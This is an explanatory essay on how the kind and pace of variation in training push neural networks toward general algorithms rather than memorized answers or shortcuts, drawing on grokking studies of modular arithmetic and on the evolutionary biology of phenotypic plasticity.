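# When training variability selects for general algorithms over memorized shortcuts

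## What are the different ways a network can fit its training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers run examples through it, compare its outputs with the right answers, and have a computer adjust the weights until the outputs match the answers. Many different internal procedures can produce the same outputs on any finite set of examples but different outputs on new inputs. Which procedure a network learns depends partly on how much its training varied and in what respect.

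One small example is addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours. You add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. So 50 + 60 is 110, but 110 + 5 is 115, which becomes 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 sums, and kept the rest for testing. A network could score well on those 3,830 sums in at least three ways.

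A network could fit its training data by storing particular training cases or tasks. This store, called a *memorized solution*, doesn't help on the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training set, where a blind guess is right about one time in 113.

The network could exploit a regularity that holds for most of the sums. Suppose the training pairs had come mostly from small numbers. Two numbers below 57 never add up to more than 112, so ordinary addition with no wrapping gets every such sum right. A *shortcut* is a simple cue or trick like this one, which predicts the right answer in most training cases but not in general. Much of the literature calls such cues "spurious", and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as near synonyms. The pair 110 and 5 is a *distinguishing case*, meaning that the shortcut and the intended rule give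 different answers (115 and 2).

The network could instead compute the sum. A *general algorithm* is an internal procedure that gives right answers on cases from the same source that were never in training. Nanda and colleagues analyzed their trained network and found one. The network turns each number n into an angle, k·n/113 of a full turn for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y to get the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113, which reaches its maximum exactly when c equals a + b modulo 113. Sums of 113 or more wrap around correctly because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. With a single k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, so the network sums the cosines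 for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). These cosines all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

The shortcut in this example is hypothetical, but *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a real one in a similar task. Chou and Hoang trained transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and in most of the training data the largest number had the same parity as the sum. When this cue held in 70% or 90% of training examples, one-layer networks scored between 90% and 100% on cases where the two parities matched, and between 1% and 20% where they differed. On the cases where they differed, guessing would have given 50%, while a network that follows the cue would be expected to score near zero.

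The three kinds of solution are best read as pure types, since real networks can mix them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models do basic arithmetic. They found a large collection of neurons that each follow a narrow rule of thumb, such as responding when a number falls in a certain range. Together, these neurons explained most of the models' accuracy, and the researchers found neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorization.

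### Why the training score does not separate them

In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100% and stayed there. Accuracy on the other sums remained low for around 10,000 passes through the training set, then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The training examples don't logically determine the answers to the sums left out, since each of those sums could have any of 113 answers without contradicting a single example. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) illustrates this with "quus", a function invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's cutoff happens to suit addition modulo 113, because two whole numbers below 57 add up to at most 112 and so never wrap around. A training set made up entirely of numbers below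 57 would therefore contain no evidence against quus, ordinary addition or addition modulo 113.

A network can fit its training data perfectly even when there is no rule to find. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, trained networks on two kinds of 97-by-97 table. One kind was addition modulo 97 with the rows, columns and answers renamed at random, which disguises the rule without removing it. The other was built from random matchings, with no underlying addition rule, though each answer still appeared once in every row and column. The networks fit the training cells of both kinds. On the remaining cells, median accuracy was 1.000 for disguised addition, while accuracy for the other tables was below 0.0014 in every run.

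Testing on left-out cases therefore exposes memorization, but it is much less effective at exposing shortcuts, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. That source, including how often it yields each kind of case, is called the *training distribution*. Researchers usually draw one batch from it and split the batch at random into training and test sets, so any regularity in one set is also present in the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures from the same source. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned the positions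 instead of the shapes. A difference between the training distribution and the cases a network is later given is called a *distribution shift*.

A shortcut that holds in only 90% of training cases would score 90% on its own, but a network with spare capacity can also memorize the exceptions and reach 100%. Telling the shortcut from the rule requires a test made up only of cases where the two give different answers, and someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can build that test.

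### How training moves the weights

Training reduces the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. For modular addition, the network assigns a probability to each of the 113 answers, and the usual loss is the average of −log(probability of the right answer) over the training examples. It approaches zero as the network becomes certain of every right answer. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands of times. The calculation uses only training examples, so performance on new cases does not directly affect it.

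Something else has to tip the balance between solutions that fit equally well. One candidate is *weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total that training minimizes as

total loss = average of −log(probability of right answer) + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If two networks give the right training answers with equal confidence, the one that needs less total weight to do it has the lower total. Weight decay thus favors economical solutions. It favors the general algorithm only when that happens to be the economical one. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, grokking did not occur without some penalty of this sort.

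The method of updating the weights also affects how a network fits its training data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno et al., 2026) compared many such methods on addition modulo 31. Every run fit the training sums, but only some went on to get the other sums right. The networks that did so all used the angle-adding procedure, but they spread it over different numbers of neurons. Of the 256 neurons in the first layer, roughly 154 took part under a standard method, and roughly 254 did when the size of the learning signal was equalized across neurons. "General algorithm" therefore refers to a procedure, which many different wirings can carry out.

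Tracking training loss instead of training accuracy helps little in telling how a network fits its data. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) followed 20 networks learning addition modulo 31. Over a stretch of 7,500 updates, every training answer stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%.

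### Learning in the weights and learning from the input

Storing the answer or rule in the weights during training is called *in-weights learning*. Transformers can also work out a task from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) measured the two separately using handwritten characters. Each input was a sequence of eight labeled images and one more image for the network to label. To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters that were not in the training data and reassigned the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence, so the network could get the answer only from the sequence. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from training with their usual labels and left the character to be labeled out of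 the eight examples, so the answer had to come from the weights.

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) studies an in-context version of modular arithmetic, replacing the single rule with a family of rules, z = ax + by modulo 29. Each of the 841 pairs (a, b) is a separate task, and plain addition is the case a = b = 1. The input contains up to 32 worked examples of x, y and z, from which the network has to infer a and b.

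The distinction between in-context and in-weights learning is separate from the one between general algorithms and memorization. The network that adds by angles has its general algorithm in the weights. Conversely, He and colleagues describe networks that memorize whole tasks, where a cruder network would memorize individual sums. They use the examples in the input only to pick out the matching task. Such a network handles new sums for a familiar (a, b) but fails when (a, b) is unfamiliar.

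### Five things that "more varied training" can mean

Claims that variety helps a network generalize often run together changes that have little in common. The examples below all use modular arithmetic.

| Change in training | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More examples | More cases of the same rule | 6,000 sums modulo 113, up from 3,800 |
| More tasks (higher *task diversity*) | More distinct rules in the data | 500 different pairs (a, b), up from 50 |
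| Faster change of the rule (lower *stability*) | The correct rule stays the same for a shorter time | A new (a, b) every 100 updates, where it used to last 10,000 |
| Noisier cues (lower *cue reliability*) | The information at hand shows less accurately which rule applies | One in five worked examples in the input has a random answer |
| More distinguishing cases | The shortcut and the rule disagree more often | 10% of the training sums wrap past 112, up from 1% |

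These are easy to confuse partly because changing one often unintentionally changes another. When Chan and colleagues raised the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600, each class became rarer, so they had to check separately that rarity alone did not explain the slower in-weights learning. A study by He and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the share of examples independently. More examples helped with unseen sums on familiar tasks, while success on unfamiliar tasks depended mainly on the number of training tasks.

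Task diversity can also stay the same while stability changes. For example, a network can train on 500 tasks shuffled together in every batch, or on the same 500 one after another for a long stretch each. He and colleagues gave every task an equal share of every batch, so their results show the effect of the number of tasks, but not of how quickly the tasks change. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) used the same family of tasks and corrupted the worked examples with random answers. Accuracy fell smoothly as the noise grew. They added the noise after training, so the result shows how well a trained network tolerates noise, but not which solution noisy training would have produced.

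Simply adding more data is the weakest remedy for a shortcut. Ordinary addition would still fit perfectly after any number of further sums with both numbers below 57. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about image datasets, which keep their systematic biases even when they are very large.

### The question, and why biology has a theory of it

What amount, speed and kind of variation in training makes gradient descent settle on a general algorithm when a memorized solution or a shortcut would also fit the data? Evolutionary biologists have a theory about a closely related question, because organisms can also be suited to one environment or able to respond to many. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, give the example of the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine when it detects chemicals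 from predators. Without those chemicals, a genetically identical flea grows neither and saves the energy.

Biologists call this *plasticity*, meaning one genotype's ability to produce different traits in different environments, including by learning. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a network's ability to keep learning after long training, but here it always has the biological meaning. Plasticity has drawbacks, and evolution does not favor it everywhere. According to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, a review of the biological theory, plasticity is advantageous when conditions are highly uncertain and the organism receives informative cues about them. Otherwise, a fixed trait does better. Those two conditions correspond closely to stability and cue reliability in the table above.

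Ku and colleagues compare in-weights learning to evolution, which changes the genes slowly, and in-context learning to plasticity, which adjusts the outcome while the genes stay the same. The comparison fits those two kinds of learning well, but it fits the contrast between memorized solutions and general algorithms more loosely. This is because the network that adds modulo 113 using angles has one fixed rule that covers every case, and it does not adjust if the task's rule changes.

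## When does evolution favor flexible organisms over fixed ones?

Organisms that always produce the best trait for their surroundings are rare or absent in nature, even though natural selection ought to favor them because they would match or beat any fixed rival. Scheiner and Holt (2012), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty*, point out that most species instead consist of individuals with a range of fixed traits. Much of the theory of plasticity is about what limits flexibility.

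Biologists describe how flexible a genotype is by its *reaction norm*, the function that relates the environment to the trait the genotype produces. In Scheiner and Holt's model it is a straight line:

trait = N + P × E,

where E describes the environment, N is the part of the trait that doesn't depend on it, and P is the slope. A fixed organism has P = 0. The further P is from zero, the more the trait changes with the surroundings.

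### Costs and limits

DeWitt, Sih and Wilson (1998), in *Costs and limits of phenotypic plasticity*, divided the obstacles to plasticity into costs and limits. A cost makes a flexible organism less fit than a fixed one even when both have the same trait. A limit keeps the flexible organism from producing the best trait.

*Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity* (Murren, Auld and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the costs of flexibility with three imaginary genotypes of the water flea *Daphnia*. One always grows a 200-micrometer spine, another always grows an 800-micrometer spine, and a flexible one grows the long spine only when it detects predators. When predators are around, the flexible fleas look the same as the fleas that always grow the long spine. If the flexible fleas still leave fewer offspring, the difference is the *cost of plasticity*.

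Long spines are also a disadvantage in water without predators, where fleas that always grow them do worse than fleas that never do. Murren and colleagues call this a cost of phenotype and argue that researchers often confuse it with a cost of plasticity. Safe water helps to separate the two. Flexible fleas grow short spines there but still carry the machinery for growing long ones, so most costs of plasticity should still show up.

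The table lists the main obstacles in DeWitt, Sih and Wilson's scheme, with hypothetical examples.

| Obstacle | Group | What it could mean for a water flea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance | Cost | Upkeep of the sensors and gene switches, even in safe water |
| Production | Cost | Growing a spine on demand takes more energy than growing the same spine by default |
| Information gathering | Cost | Checking for predators takes time away from feeding |
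| Developmental error | Cost | Spines grown on demand vary more around the right length |
| Genetic side effects | Cost | The genes for flexibility also harm some other trait |
| Unreliable cues | Limit | A harmless fish sets off spine growth |
| Lag | Limit | Predators arrive before the spine is ready |
| Narrow range | Limit | The flexible flea can't grow a spine longer than 700 micrometers |

The border between the groups is not sharp. A later simulation study, *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, treats developmental error as a limit, because an organism that develops imprecisely fails to produce the best trait.

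### A break-even rule

A simple model shows how these obstacles trade off against the benefits. Suppose there are two environments, each with its own best trait, and the more common one occurs with probability p. An organism scores 1 if its trait matches the environment and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed organism with the trait for the common environment scores p on average. A flexible organism follows a cue that is right with probability q in either environment, and it pays c for its flexibility every time, so it averages q − c. Flexibility therefore wins when

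q − c > p.

With q = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the flexible organism averages 0.8. It does better than the fixed organism if the common environment occurs 70% of the time, because the fixed organism then averages 0.7. If the common environment occurs 85% of the time, the fixed organism averages 0.85 and does better, though without the penalty c the flexible organism would average 0.9 and still come out ahead.

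A fixed organism can do better than a flexible one even when flexibility carries no fitness penalty. Suppose the common environment occurs in 95% of lifetimes (p = 0.95) and the cue is correct 90% of the time (q = 0.9). In 1,000 lifetimes, the rare environment occurs 50 times, and the cue correctly indicates it in 45 of them. The common environment occurs 950 times, and the cue wrongly indicates the rare one in 95 of them. A cue for the rare environment is therefore right in only 45 of 140 cases, so an organism does better to ignore it.

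*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* recounts a study by Carroll and Corneli of how long male soapberry bugs guard their mates against rivals. In Oklahoma, the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably from one generation to the next, and males adjust their guarding to the ratio they have encountered. In Florida, where the ratio is steadier, males guard for a fixed time, and they didn't adjust even when the researchers varied the ratio in the laboratory. The males and females a bug meets are a good cue to the ratio in both places, but the cue adds little in Florida because the ratio there is close to what the bug's ancestors experienced.

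### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a missing spine is fatal and an unneeded one is wasteful, a flea should grow the spine on weak evidence, or always. The rule also leaves out compromise traits that do tolerably well in both environments, and it assumes that the population has had time to adapt, which depends on how fast its surroundings change.

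A subtler problem is that the rule averages over individuals, which works when members of the same generation face different environments. When they all face the same environment and it changes between generations, growth compounds across generations. A lineage's long-run success then depends on its *geometric mean* fitness, the nth root of the product of its fitness over n generations, so one terrible generation can undo many good ones.

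This can reverse the answer. If p = 0.85, q = 0.9 and c = 0.1 as before, but a mismatched organism scores 0.2 so that a bad year doesn't wipe out the lineage, the ordinary average still favors the fixed organism, 0.88 to 0.82. But the fixed organism's geometric mean is 1^0.85 × 0.2^0.15, or about 0.79. If each flexible organism receives its own independent cue, about nine in ten get it right every generation, and the flexible lineage beats the fixed one with a steady 0.82. If they all rely on the same cue, they all go wrong together one generation in ten, and their geometric mean falls to 0.9^0.9 × 0.1^0.1, or about 0.72, which is below the fixed lineage's 0.79.

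When no cue is good enough, a lineage can still protect itself by *bet-hedging*, accepting lower average reproductive success in return for fewer disasters. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model in which parents could produce flexible offspring, fixed offspring or both. When conditions could change every generation and mismatches between offspring and environment were very damaging, the most successful parents produced a mixture.

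Whether evolution favors flexibility also depends on when the environment changes. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity* (Scheiner, 2013) simulated organisms whose traits became fixed during development and faced selection later. Environmental change between generations favored plasticity, but change within a generation could make cues unreliable, because the environment at selection differed from the one during development.

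The break-even rule has exceptions. Scheiner and Holt simulated 50 neighboring populations and found that random variation in conditions after development favored plasticity, though it might be expected to weaken the case for flexibility. When organisms also moved between populations before selection, they evolved reaction norms much steeper than the best one, which Scheiner and Holt interpret as a form of bet-hedging. The rule is a good guide to the direction of each factor's effect when only that factor changes, but it is less reliable when several change together.

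### Predictability within a lifetime and between generations

An animal that learns uses its own past experience as its cue. The biologist David Stephens showed in 1991 that the common description of learning as an adaptation to a changing world is only half right, because "change" covers two things. One is predictability between generations, which is how well the best behavior for the parents predicts the best behavior for the offspring. The other is predictability within a lifetime, which is how well an animal's early experience predicts what will work for it later.

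Evolution favors learning most when the world differs from generation to generation but stays stable during each life. If the world is predictable between generations, an inherited preference will usually be right, so the animal doesn't need to learn. Learning is also useless if the world is unpredictable within a lifetime, because whatever the animal learns soon stops being true. In the break-even rule, predictability between generations raises p and predictability within a lifetime raises q. These two kinds of predictability correspond to stability and cue reliability, which Ku and colleagues later varied when training transformers.

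Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested the idea on fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). Flies chose between two surfaces for laying eggs after encountering quinine, a bitter chemical, on one of them. By choosing which eggs founded the next generation, the researchers separately controlled how often the same surface was the best choice across generations and how often the flies' experience indicated the best choice. They kept replicate populations under different combinations for 30 generations. Some patterns of change led to better learning and others selected against it, so change alone was not enough to favor learning.

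In a second experiment, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), Dunlap and Stephens tested whether selection could tune learning to one kind of cue. They paired quinine with colors and with odors and made one pairing more reliable than the other. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which odor had been the more reliable cue learned about odor more readily and about color less readily. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know without training, cites the work to support the idea that the reliability of associations in a species' past shapes what it learns easily. The result also makes it harder to place organisms on a single scale from fixed to flexible, since the same flies became more flexible about one cue and less flexible about the other.

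Both experiments controlled the statistics of the environment directly, which observational studies like the one on soapberry bugs can't do. But they didn't measure how much the ability to learn itself reduces fitness. A population can lose that ability because unreliable experience leads to bad choices, even if being able to learn has no other disadvantage.

### How a flexible response becomes fixed

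If conditions stay the same for long enough, a response that once needed a trigger can become permanent. Conrad Waddington, a British developmental biologist, showed this in the laboratory in the 1950s. He heated fruit fly pupae to 40°C for four hours, and some grew into adults that lacked a small cross-vein in the wing. He bred from those flies and repeated the treatment every generation, and the share that responded grew. After about 14 generations, a few flies lacked the vein without being heated. He bred from these and produced lines in which most flies lacked it at normal temperatures.

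Waddington called this *genetic assimilation*. The original population already contained many gene variants that each made the vein slightly easier to lose, so the heat did not have to alter the flies' genes. At normal temperatures, the variants' effect was too weak to see. Heat made some flies lose the vein, and breeding from those flies concentrated the variants until their descendants lost it without heat.

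Waddington selected for the missing vein, and not against flexibility, so the experiment doesn't show that flexibility is costly. A cost could push in the same direction, though. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* models one by multiplying an organism's chance of survival by

exp(−½ (P/ω)²),

where P is the summed value of its plasticity genes and a smaller ω means a higher cost. When P equals ω, survival is about 61% of that of a fixed organism with an identical trait. The organism pays this penalty even where its plasticity has no effect on the trait. In a constant environment, selection would then favor genes that produce the right trait without a trigger.

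Organisms can also lose flexibility that does them no harm, because mutations break genes they aren't using. Murren and colleagues describe an experiment by Maughan and colleagues on *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that forms tough spores when food runs short. The researchers grew five populations for 6,000 generations without any selection for making spores, and all five lost the ability. They measured the mutation rate to predict how fast the loss would occur from mutation alone, then compared the prediction with the actual speed. In four populations, they found no sign that selection had sped up the loss. In the fifth, selection seemed to have sped it up, but the responsible mutation might have spread only because it happened to occur alongside a beneficial one.

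### The trouble with measured costs

The bacteria fit a broader pattern. For decades biologists expected to find costs of plasticity easily, but mostly they didn't.

In the usual test, researchers raise the same set of genotypes in two environments and measure their fitness in one of them. They then use regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to fit

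fitness in environment 1 = β₀ + β₁ × (trait in environment 1) + β₂ × (trait in environment 2).

Among genotypes with the same trait value in environment 1, the more plastic ones are those whose value differs more in environment 2. If plasticity raises the trait value in environment 2, a negative β₂ indicates that the more plastic of these genotypes tend to have lower fitness.

Van Buskirk and Steiner collected 536 such tests in 2009. Murren and colleagues report that 262 of the estimates were positive, 262 negative and 12 zero, the split expected if plasticity had no effect on fitness. About 20% were statistically significant in each direction, more than chance alone should produce. Murren and colleagues suggest that researchers may have left null results unpublished, or tested several genetically related traits and counted each separately. Real costs in some species and real benefits in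 others could produce the same pattern.

Latta and colleagues, whose work the same review discusses, compared the activity of more than 900 genes in *Daphnia* that tolerate a wide range of salt levels and *Daphnia* that tolerate a narrow one. They found no difference between the two groups in the amount of gene activity, the length of the proteins or the energy used.

Costs are more likely to show up in learning, because brains use a lot of energy. In earlier selection experiments, fruit flies bred for better learning competed less well as larvae, and guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer young. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) looked for such costs in the parasitoid wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, using four lines they had bred for quick learning and four control lines. Each wasp spent an hour with food on a blue or yellow background,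 then chose between the colors in a T-shaped maze a day later. Ten generations of selection raised the learning score from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 means no learned preference and 100 means a perfect one.

The fast learners matched the controls in fat, number of eggs, number of offspring and leg length, a standard measure of body size. They had better memory after one day, and their memory over the next four days was no worse than the controls'. Their estimated death rate was 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 12% lower to 69% higher, so the data are consistent with either a sizable reduction in lifespan or none.

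The only sign of a disadvantage came after the researchers relaxed the selection. By generation 32, lines they had stopped selecting still scored 16.6 points above the controls, but 8.5 points below lines they had kept selecting every six or seven generations. Liefting and colleagues interpreted this as a slow return to ordinary learning, and therefore as a hint of a small disadvantage. The evidence for a return is indirect, because scores fluctuated too much between generations to compare with generation 10, and the extra rounds of selection could have improved one group without the other declining.

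### Digital organisms

Simulations let researchers choose which disadvantages flexibility can have. In *Exploring the costs of phenotypic plasticity for evolvable digital organisms*, Miras (2024) evolved virtual robots that had to move in one direction and then another, for 30 seconds each. Flexible robots received a signal for the direction and could rebuild their controllers, or both controllers and bodies, in response. The signal was free and always correct, and rebuilding used no energy. The setup allowed only genetic disadvantages, in which a gene that helps with one trait or with regulation disrupts another.

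When the two directions were right and left, the flexible robots did far better, and the fixed ones barely moved on average. When the directions were right and down, flexibility brought no significant advantage, because a fixed robot could travel diagonally and cover about 71% of the full distance in each direction. The break-even rule omits this kind of compromise. In two of the runs, the flexible robots evolved to take the same path whatever the signal.

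Even the successful flexible robots were much slower than robots that had evolved only to move right. Miras attributes the gap to genetic costs but acknowledges that something else could be responsible. The comparison is also less strict than the one with the water fleas, because the faster robots evolved for only one task.

*The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) studies short computer programs that copy themselves. A program's traits are the logical operations it carries out, and the numbers it receives from its environment can change which of its instructions run. To test whether plasticity is a disadvantage, Fortuna sampled 512,000 programs, 1,000 for every possible combination of nine operations, so that programs with the same traits in one environment could differ in how they behaved in others. More plastic programs reproduced more slowly and failed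 to reproduce more often. But a program that runs more instructions takes longer to copy itself and also gives the environment more chances to change what it does, so length may explain both the plasticity and the poorer reproduction.

### Hidden costs, and other brakes on flexibility

One reply is that plasticity does have costs, but the standard test misses them. De Lisle and Rowe (2023) argue in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* that differences in *condition*, the total resources available to an individual, can hide these costs. A rich household may have both a larger house and a more expensive car than a poor one, even though money spent on the house can't go toward the car. Similarly, a well-fed organism may be both more plastic and fitter.

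Suppose one extra unit of resources raises an organism's fitness by 0.5 through better general health, and also produces one unit of plasticity, which lowers fitness by 0.2. Fitness then rises by 0.3 with each unit of plasticity, so a researcher who hasn't measured condition will conclude that plasticity is beneficial. In De Lisle and Rowe's first model, the harm from plasticity is detectable only if it is larger than the whole direct benefit of being in good condition, which they consider unlikely. In their second model, condition affects the trait instead. This also hides the harm, though less so when fitness is measured in the poorer of the two environments, which could explain why researchers find harm from plasticity more often under stress.

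De Lisle and Rowe use mathematical models and no new data, so they show that the fitness penalties of plasticity could go undetected, not that they do. They also mention a simpler possibility, that plasticity evolves mainly in traits where the penalty is small. A survey of plastic traits would then find mostly small penalties, because traits with large ones never became plastic.

The other reply is that theory can explain limited plasticity without large costs. Under the break-even rule, an organism whose flexibility has no cost and whose cue is right 80% of the time scores 0.8, the same as one with a 90% cue and a cost of 0.1. Poor information can therefore limit plasticity as much as a high cost can. Scheiner and Holt consider limits of this sort a more promising general explanation than costs. *Plasticity constrained*, a 2002 study by Langerhans and DeWitt, gives the example of freshwater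 snails whose cues are so broad that they develop defenses against fish that pose little danger to them.

Murren and colleagues emphasize another limit on flexibility, called relaxed selection. A gene that matters only in a rare environment faces selection only when that environment occurs. Harmful mutations in it persist for longer and useful ones spread more slowly, so a specialist that always relies on the gene will tend to become better at using it than a flexible organism, even though flexibility does not itself reduce fitness. The theory is well developed, but few studies have tested it directly.

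The ordinary drawbacks of flexibility may matter most for learning after all. Murren and colleagues point out that a learner has to try out behaviors, including bad ones, before it settles on a good one, and needs a nervous system that can keep track of the results. Scheiner and Holt likewise expect the drawbacks to matter more for behavior, which can change faster than the environment does, than for traits that take a long time to develop. Measuring a wasp's fat reserves and egg counts wouldn't show how much it loses by making mistakes while it learns. Suppose an animal chooses correctly half the time during its first five days in new conditions, and always after that. If conditions last for 50 days, it is right 95% of the time overall, but if they last for only 10 days, it is right 75% of the time. Compared with a fixed rival that is right 85% of the time, the learner does better in the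 first case and worse in the second, even though its ability to learn is the same in both.

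## How fast must conditions change, compared with the speed of learning?

The break-even rule shows whether flexibility is advantageous in the long run, but natural selection acts only on the organisms alive at the time. If conditions change only between generations, each organism lives in a single environment. A flexible organism is then less fit than a fixed one with the right trait for that environment, by the fitness penalty of plasticity, and only its descendants could benefit from its flexibility. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated this situation and found that flexibility can still evolve if the population adapts slowly compared with how often its environment changes. Gradient descent also adapts at some speed, so the same condition might determine when training favors a general rule.

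### Ten environments and a penalty on flexibility

Each organism in the simulation consists of two numbers, a and b, which produce its trait:

P = a + bC,

where C is a cue from the environment. This is the straight-line reaction norm again, and an organism with b = 0 is fixed. There are ten environments, each with its own cue and its own best trait. The best trait is always 6 − 2C, so an organism with a = 6 and b = −2 fits all ten perfectly. An organism's performance is

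−(average distance between its trait and the best trait) − λ|b|,

with λ = 0.1. The average covers only the environments that the organism itself experiences. The last term is the cost of plasticity. The perfectly flexible organism loses 0.2 in every environment, while a fixed organism that happens to match its surroundings loses nothing.

The population has 1,000 organisms, which all start with a = b = 0. Better performers leave more offspring, and each offspring inherits its parent's a and b with small random changes. Rago and colleagues varied how long each environment lasted.

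When organisms met ten environments in a lifetime, flexibility helped each organism directly, and the population reached the perfect flexible response in under 3,000 generations. When the environment changed every 4,000 generations, the average slope b ended up at zero, and the population had to adapt again after every change. At the intermediate rate of one new environment per generation, the population still evolved the perfect flexible response, even though no organism ever used its flexibility to cope with a second environment and every organism incurred a fitness penalty for having it.

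Rago and colleagues calculated the long-run losses from flexibility and from adapting afresh, and found that flexibility was better in every setting they simulated, even when changes were rare. With slow change, selection therefore led the population to the worse long-term outcome.

### Fitting first, then shedding

The populations in the slow environments went through two phases after each change. At first their traits were wrong, and mutations in either a or b could bring them closer to the new target. Both a and b changed, and the population's fit to past environments improved along with its fit to the current one. Once the trait matched the target, the population could improve only by shrinking b, which reduced the penalty, and adjusting a to keep the trait the same. Performance in the current environment then rose slowly, while the fit to past environments got worse.

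A population that changes environment every generation never reaches the second phase. It enters each new environment with the slope it has evolved so far, and selection there corrects that slope slightly. The corrections vary in direction from one environment to the next, but on average they move the population toward the slope that fits all ten.

Biologists had a different explanation for such results, called lineage selection, in which flexible variants that coexist with fixed ones for many generations can win because they do better across several environments. To test whether this was necessary, Rago and colleagues reduced the population to a single genotype. Each step produced one mutant, which replaced the original if it was fitter and was discarded otherwise, so variants never coexisted for long. The results hardly changed, and flexibility still evolved when the environment changed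 every generation but not when it changed every 40,000 generations.

The two explanations also make different predictions about smaller mutations, which give lineage selection less variety to work on but also slow adaptation. When Rago and colleagues made mutations 100 times smaller and kept the environment changing every 4,000 generations, the population now evolved the perfect flexible response, though it took much longer. Flexibility also evolved with a single genotype when they made mutations 1,000 times smaller and changed the environment every 40,000 generations. These runs are the best evidence that the speed of adaptation itself determines whether flexibility evolves.

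The result depends on flexibility carrying a penalty. Without one, nothing drives the second phase, and slow adaptation only delays the flexible response. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that measured penalties for plasticity are small or absent in most traits, as the previous section described. They argue that unreliable cues would create the same conflict between short-term and long-term performance, but their simulations used perfect cues.

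### A two-number example with gradient descent

The following example is an original illustration, not a published experiment. A model with two adjustable numbers outputs a + bc. The cue c is +1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and the right answer always equals the cue. The general rule is a = 0 and b = 1. A fixed answer also works for as long as one condition lasts: a = 1 and b = 0 when the cue is +1, or a = −1 and b = 0 when it is −1. Training minimizes

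loss = ½(a + bc − c)² + (λ/2)b²,

with λ = 0.01 and a step size η of 0.1. When the cue is +1, the error is r = a + b − 1, and each step of gradient descent changes the two numbers by

Δa = −ηr and Δb = −η(r + λb).

The error therefore shrinks by about 2η, or 20%, per step. It falls to about 37% of its starting value in roughly 1/(2η) = 5 steps, which is its time constant.

Once the error is close to zero, the penalty lowers b, and a rises to compensate. The two share the adjustment equally, so b shrinks by ηλ/2, or 0.05%, per step. The time constant for losing the general rule is therefore 2/(ηλ) = 2,000 steps, 400 times the time constant for fitting.

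Suppose training starts with a = b = 0 and a cue of +1. Both numbers soon reach about ½, which gives the right answer. If the cue then changes to −1, the output is ½ − ½ = 0 when it should be −1. Gradient descent then lowers a and raises b by equal amounts until they reach about 0 and 1. The model can find the general rule from two conditions, but whether it keeps the rule depends on how long each condition lasts. The table gives the values after the model has settled into a repeating cycle.

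| Steps per condition | a at the end of a +1 period | b at the end of a +1 period | First answer after the cue changes to −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | +1.0 |

With 100 steps per condition, a stays within 0.05 of zero and b between about 0.95 and 0.99. With 10,000 steps, the model alternates between two fixed answers and gets the first case after every change almost completely wrong. It relearns the general rule after each change, with b returning to about 0.98 within 30 steps, then loses it over the next several thousand. The slow biological simulations go through the same two phases.

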